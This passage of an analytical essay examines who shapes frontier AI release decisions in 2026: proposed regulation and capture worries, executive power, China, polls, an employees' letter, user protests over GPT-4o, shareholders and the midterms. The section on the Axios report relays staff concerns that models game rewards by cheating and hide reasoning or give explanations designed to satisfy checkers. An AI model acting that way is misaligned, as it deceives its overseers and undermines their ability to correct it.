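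The main gap in OpenAI's statement is enforcement. Altman and Brockman didn't say who would set the limits, what governments would do, or what would happen to a company that ignored them. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) quotes Altman calling it "a high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot. OpenAI complained of having to make safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards. Shared standards would solve that problem only if someone could check compliance, and Amodei's proposal at least names possible inspectors.

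### Would the biggest companies write their own rules?

Critics suspect that Anthropic wants regulation because it would hurt rivals. Economists call it regulatory capture when an industry gains control over the rules meant to restrain it. In 2025 David Sacks, then a White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of pursuing regulatory capture by spreading fear. After the November essay, Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video start-up, argued that regulation would let companies rich enough to employ many lawyers write the rules and shut others out (Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026)).

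Much depends on which companies the rules cover. Amodei has said he wants them to apply entirely or mainly to frontier companies. But according to *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile piece on the conservative website Hot Air, Anthropic's lobbyists circulated a draft bill in Congress that defined a frontier model as one whose training took 10²⁵ calculations. The largest models now take about 10²⁷, and California and New York set their thresholds at 10²⁶. If the largest training run cost $1 billion, one at the draft's threshold would cost about $10 million on the same hardware, which a well-funded start-up could afford.

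This is a strong criticism of the draft but not of regulation in general, because Congress could set a higher threshold or, like California, apply the main duties only to companies with large revenues. After the draft leaked in October, one of Anthropic's senior lobbyists promised to revise it, at least on whether federal rules would override state ones. The leak gave critics a chance to change the proposal before it became law. According to UA.News, the economist Alex Tabarrok responded to the charge of regulatory capture by saying that real capture usually happens slowly and out of sight, whereas people are arguing about AI rules in public and most are wary of the industry.

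The speed limit is an odd way for a company to protect a lead, because it applies when a company builds a significantly more capable model, and a 60-day wait would give followers time to catch up. It would suit a company that had fallen behind, and some critics think Anthropic has. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, and it says the last one leads one index of programming ability. Anthropic could benefit from a rule that slowed Google, but it would face the same rule whenever it moved ahead.

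Hot Air made a different complaint about capture, arguing that the outside evaluators would come from the same small AI safety movement as Anthropic's founders. Many evaluators do share that background, and former colleagues of a company's staff may not inspect it strictly. But Hot Air offered little evidence that Anthropic effectively controls all of them, and it overlooked government testers such as CAISSI and Britain's AISI. The risk is still worth guarding against, and a law could let the government choose each company's evaluators, make companies pay for them through a common fund, and bar evaluators from working for a company they had recently inspected.

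### Could a president misuse the power?

Le Pogam also objected that Amodei says a great deal about controlling AI and nothing about controlling the officials who could switch it off. The Fable 5 case partly supports this objection. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic had refused to let the American military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put the company on a national security blacklist. There is no proof that this dispute influenced the June order, and the government lifted the controls after Anthropic improved its safeguards. But the official who justified the order cited Anthropic's attitude, which is a different matter from the danger of the model.

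Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, and Bove pointed out that open hostility with the government could have threatened those plans. A company in that position may give in even to a demand it thinks is unlawful. An official could use the same pressure to get a favour unrelated to safety, such as a change in how a chatbot answers political questions.

Amodei proposes limiting the power to particular risks and making officials follow a defined procedure. For an emergency order, officials might have to give written reasons and let the company appeal to a court, and the order would expire after two weeks unless they renewed it with new evidence. Lutnick's letter would not have met the two-week limit, since it applied "until further notice". A procedure wouldn't solve the whole problem if the White House also directed the agency that did the testing, so CAISSI's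 recent loss of independence weakens Amodei's proposal to let it set the thresholds.

Officials can intervene in these decisions even when no law specifically gives them that power. The Trump administration stopped Fable 5 using a law that experts doubted it could use this way. A narrower law might protect companies better from arbitrary orders, provided that it also prevented officials from using the older, vaguer laws.

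### What about rivals abroad?

An American law wouldn't bind Chinese companies. Hot Air pointed to Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which came out on 4 November and scored only 0.6 points below GPT-6 Astra on one index, though a single public index can make open models look closer to the leading models than they are. According to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Trump rejected Amodei's first call for a slowdown in September, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". China's state-run *Global Times* also rejected the call, describing it as a plan to exclude China.

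In his November essay, Amodei wrote that the best American models are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If each 60-day wait delayed American companies by the full 60 days and Chinese companies not at all, a six-month lead would be gone after three generations of models and a one-year lead after six. In practice, American companies would lose less time because they would keep working with older models. The objection is still stronger against a rule that delays every generation than against a test that holds back an occasional dangerous model.

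Amodei would try to preserve the lead by other means, through tighter controls on the export of advanced chips and limits on China's remote use of data centres abroad. Mowshowitz agreed that the United States could slow China this way and had enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. Hot Air replied that chip controls become less effective as China finds other sources of computing power. Both sides' arguments depend on how quickly China finds them, which is hard to predict.

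China's AI safety framework warns of a trend towards recursive self-improvement, and in September the Chinese and American governments agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. But they would find it much harder to agree on a speed limit on AI development than on rules for launches. Each country can see what the other's companies release, but it could observe little of a secret model that is helping to design its successor. Hot Air was probably right that no Chinese company would admit Western auditors, and American companies would presumably be just as unwilling to admit Chinese ones.

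## Do the public, employees, users and investors affect the decision?

In the United States, companies still make most release decisions themselves. But they need people to work for them, pay for their products and buy their shares, and voters choose the politicians who could regulate them. It is fairly easy to show that these groups have opinions about releasing AI, but much harder to show that those opinions have changed a release.

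### What people tell pollsters

In a spring 2025 Gallup survey of more than 3,000 American adults, four in five chose to have the government "maintain rules for AI safety and data security" even if this meant developing AI more slowly, as Gold (2025) reported in *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*. About one in ten instead chose faster development with fewer rules.

Gallup's question combined safety and data security, so someone who worried only about stolen medical records could give the same answer as someone who feared a new biological weapon. The only downside it included was slower progress, and people might have answered differently if it had included losing a lead to China.

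In June 2025, the Pew Research Center asked about 5,000 American adults whether AI would make people better or worse at thinking creatively. About half expected it to make them worse, according to Blaze Media's *The divisive issue that could decide the midterms now has $200 million* (2026). In Pew's own report, 16% expected an improvement. These answers are predictions about human ability, and someone who expects a decline may still not want the government to keep image generators off the market.

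Wording can change the result even when the same people answer. Fox News' *How do voters feel about AI?* describes a survey of 1,005 registered voters in November 2025. Half thought AI was a good thing in their daily lives, but only 37% thought it was good for society. Among those with jobs, 51% thought it was good for their current job and 43% for their long-term career. A year later, two-thirds of voters in NBC's midterm exit poll thought AI would do society more harm than good. Opinion probably worsened during 2026, but the two polls asked different questions, so they can't show by how much.

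People have also kept using AI while worrying about it. Pew found that 34% of American adults had used ChatGPT by early 2025, up from 18% in 2023. People can use a product and still want it regulated, but a company that watches its sales more closely than the polls will see little sign that the public wants it to wait. None of these surveys asked whether a company should release a particular model, and no developer has publicly given a poll as its reason for withholding one.

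### The employees' letter

In late July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies published a statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They argued that AI might soon automate AI research and advance faster than people could understand or control it, and that competition discouraged every company and country from slowing down alone. They asked the American government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

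One copy of the statement lists 1,171 signatories, and the number soon passed 1,200. They included Amodei and four of his co-founders at Anthropic, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and senior managers at Google DeepMind, so the statement was not simply a protest by staff against their bosses.

The signatories did not ask any company to delay a model. As Mowshowitz pointed out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, people could sign if they wanted to prepare for a slowdown but didn't think it was time for one. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* gives examples of their disagreements. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI didn't know what form the tools should take and hoped they wouldn't become excessive. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but signed because he preferred having a plan to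 panicking in a crisis.

Gold (2026) reports in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* that OpenAI agreed companies might need to pace development and hoped to contribute to government-led work. Anthropic welcomed the "broad agreement". Meta declined to comment, and Google did not immediately respond.

John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who now works at the AI company Thinking Machines, thought the letter would help by making it common knowledge that each company saw a possible need to coordinate. In the earlier example of two developers with a shared loss, a public statement by one company's leaders might make the other less afraid of holding back alone. But signers give up very little by signing, so the letter shouldn't reassure anyone much. OpenAI paused some of its training in August, but it gave other reasons.

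Employees can have great power when they act together. In November 2023, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave after the board dismissed Altman, the chief executive, and he was back within days. However, they weren't opposing a release. Google launched Bard even though its testers urged it not to. Employees don't always favour caution, either. Two of LaMDA's developers left Google because it wouldn't release their work.

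### What unnamed staff told Axios

On 24 November 2026, Axios reported that some staff at OpenAI and Anthropic thought unreleased models were becoming too powerful to control. It cited more than two dozen people familiar with internal discussions. According to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*, these people described debates about whether to keep future frontier models inside the companies and whether to train new ones at all. Some wanted training to stop, while others thought the problems could be fixed. Business Today reported that one option was to offer the models only through products for businesses, scientists and mathematicians.

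The sources worried that reinforcement learning can teach a model to get its reward by cheating, and that the most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning or gave explanations designed to satisfy the people checking them. Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed* quotes one researcher as saying that models smarter than people would "be able to trick us successfully".

Some employees also feared that executives would put profit before safety. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* notes that the report neither named these employees nor included executives' response to that charge. Only the companies' spokespeople went on record. OpenAI's spokesperson said that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might hold back even if doing so hurt its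 own interests.

Two dozen is a lot of anonymous sources for one report, and staff may have good reasons to stay anonymous, such as keeping their jobs. But both companies employ thousands of people, so "some" could mean a few employees or hundreds. The letter is better evidence than the Axios report of how many employees were worried, though the report is more useful for showing how far a few of them wanted to go.

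Six days later, Anthropic announced its pause in general release and training delay. The Axios report can't have caused the training delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, points out that the company had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its prospectus on 26 October. Amodei also rejected what the most worried staff wanted. He wrote that stopping or pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable", according to WPXI.

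Staff probably influence releases more through their ordinary work than through letters or leaks. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of internal tests, which employees had to design, run and report honestly.

### Users who wanted GPT-4o back

OpenAI has twice removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. The first time was on 7 August 2025, when it launched GPT-5 and took the older models off the menu without warning. Users protested on Reddit and X. Some had built their work around GPT-4o, and others felt they had lost a friend. Within about a day, Altman promised to restore it for paying customers. OpenAI later explained that some of them had needed more time to move work such as "creative ideation" to a new model, and that they preferred GPT-4o's warmth. OpenAI had withdrawn a flattering update to the same model that April.

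In January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, which would be about 800,000 people if the figure referred to ChatGPT's roughly 800 million weekly users. Thousands of people signed petitions against the removal, but this time OpenAI went ahead. By then, several families had sued the company, claiming that conversations with ChatGPT had contributed to their relatives' suicides. OpenAI gave low use and better replacements as its reasons, so it is unclear whether the lawsuits affected its decision.

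The protest of August 2025 changed a company's decision in favour of more access. Customers have also pushed for looser safeguards. According to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), Anthropic designed its September updates to Fable and Mythos partly to answer complaints about cost, data sharing and too many refusals.

This pressure is uneven because a programmer notices when a filter blocks a harmless request, but a hospital never learns that the same filter prevented an attack on it. People who lose a model also know what they are missing, while hardly anyone campaigns for a model they have never used. A company with doubts about a model will therefore find it easier to withhold the model than to withdraw it after release.

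### Shareholders

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. The company raised more than $107 billion from the listing and related private sales, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). It announced its delays eleven days after trading began. The table shows how the share price moved around that time.

| Point in November 2026 | Share price |
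|---|---|
| Price in the initial sale | $83.00 |
| Close on the first day, 19 November | $97.17 |
| Low on 25 November, the day after the Axios report | $73.85 |
| Last close before Amodei's essay | $91.88 |
| Close on 30 November, the day of the essay | $106.45 |

The figure for the low comes from Profile.ru's *Anthropic отложит подготовку новой ИИ-модели минимум на шесть недель*, a Russian report. Investors were selling AI shares generally that month, so the Axios report may have had little to do with the low. The price had already recovered by 24% before the essay appeared. Tech Trenches adds that the index provider MSCI was adding Anthropic to its global indexes at the close on 30 November, which forced some funds to buy the shares that day. The rise therefore shows only that the announcement didn't scare investors away, not that they liked the delays.

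Shareholders who dislike a delay can do little about it except sell. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) explains that public shareholders have no say in how Anthropic is run. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as saying that the founders will largely control the company through a special class of share. Selling can still hurt the company, because a low share price makes it more expensive to raise money for computing and makes shares less useful for attracting staff.

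A stock-market listing doesn't prevent a company from holding back a model. Google had been listed for 17 years when it announced LaMDA and kept it private, and it abandoned that restraint because of a popular rival product. Investors can also punish a hasty launch, as they did when Google's advertisement for Bard contained a mistake.

Anthropic's delays are a weak test of whether it would hold back if that became expensive. It chose to delay training before it was listed, and it had plenty of cash. It also kept selling new products. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* notes that it had continued to update Mythos and Fable, and Tech Trenches dates the latest versions to 9 November, ten days before the listing. A harder test would be holding back a finished model after a rival had taken the lead and while Anthropic's sales were falling.

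Tech Trenches also complained that nobody outside Anthropic could check the original training date or see when training begins. But it conceded that the company had probably moved something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. In the same prospectus, Anthropic warned that safety measures could slow its progress and cost it revenue. This should make it harder for shareholders to claim later that the company misled them about delays.

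### The midterm elections

Two political funding networks backed opposing approaches to AI regulation in the elections of 3 November 2026. Leading the Future, which wants light federal regulation, got money from OpenAI's Brockman and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Public First, which wants stricter rules, had received half of its $80 million from Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. Voters and the AI industry were therefore trying to influence each other.

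*AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, a Bloomberg report published by NDTV Profit, states that 10 of the 17 congressional candidates Public First backed won (59%), compared with 41 of the 48 Leading the Future backed (85%), with two races still undecided. But Leading the Future had supported many candidates in safe seats, so its higher rate doesn't show that voters preferred its policies. Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI law, lost his primary even though Public First spent $15 million supporting him and Leading the Future spent $8 million opposing him.

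*Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that both networks largely stayed out of the general election contests. Several Democrats won after campaigning against data centres, the buildings that house AI companies' computers. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that data centres were a major factor for over half of voters, though not the most important issue. Another CBS News exit-poll report (2026) found that the vote was mainly about the economy and Trump. A person who votes against a data centre may be thinking about the environment or the local water supply rather than whether a company should release its next model.

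The new Congress doesn't meet until January 2027, so its members can't have changed any release in 2026. They will include Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 53. Democrats will control the House of Representatives, so they will be able to hold hearings and demand documents. Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, wants Congress to hear directly from the employees behind the Axios report, which would put some of their claims on record. A law to block dangerous models would be harder to pass, because it would need Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in each chamber.
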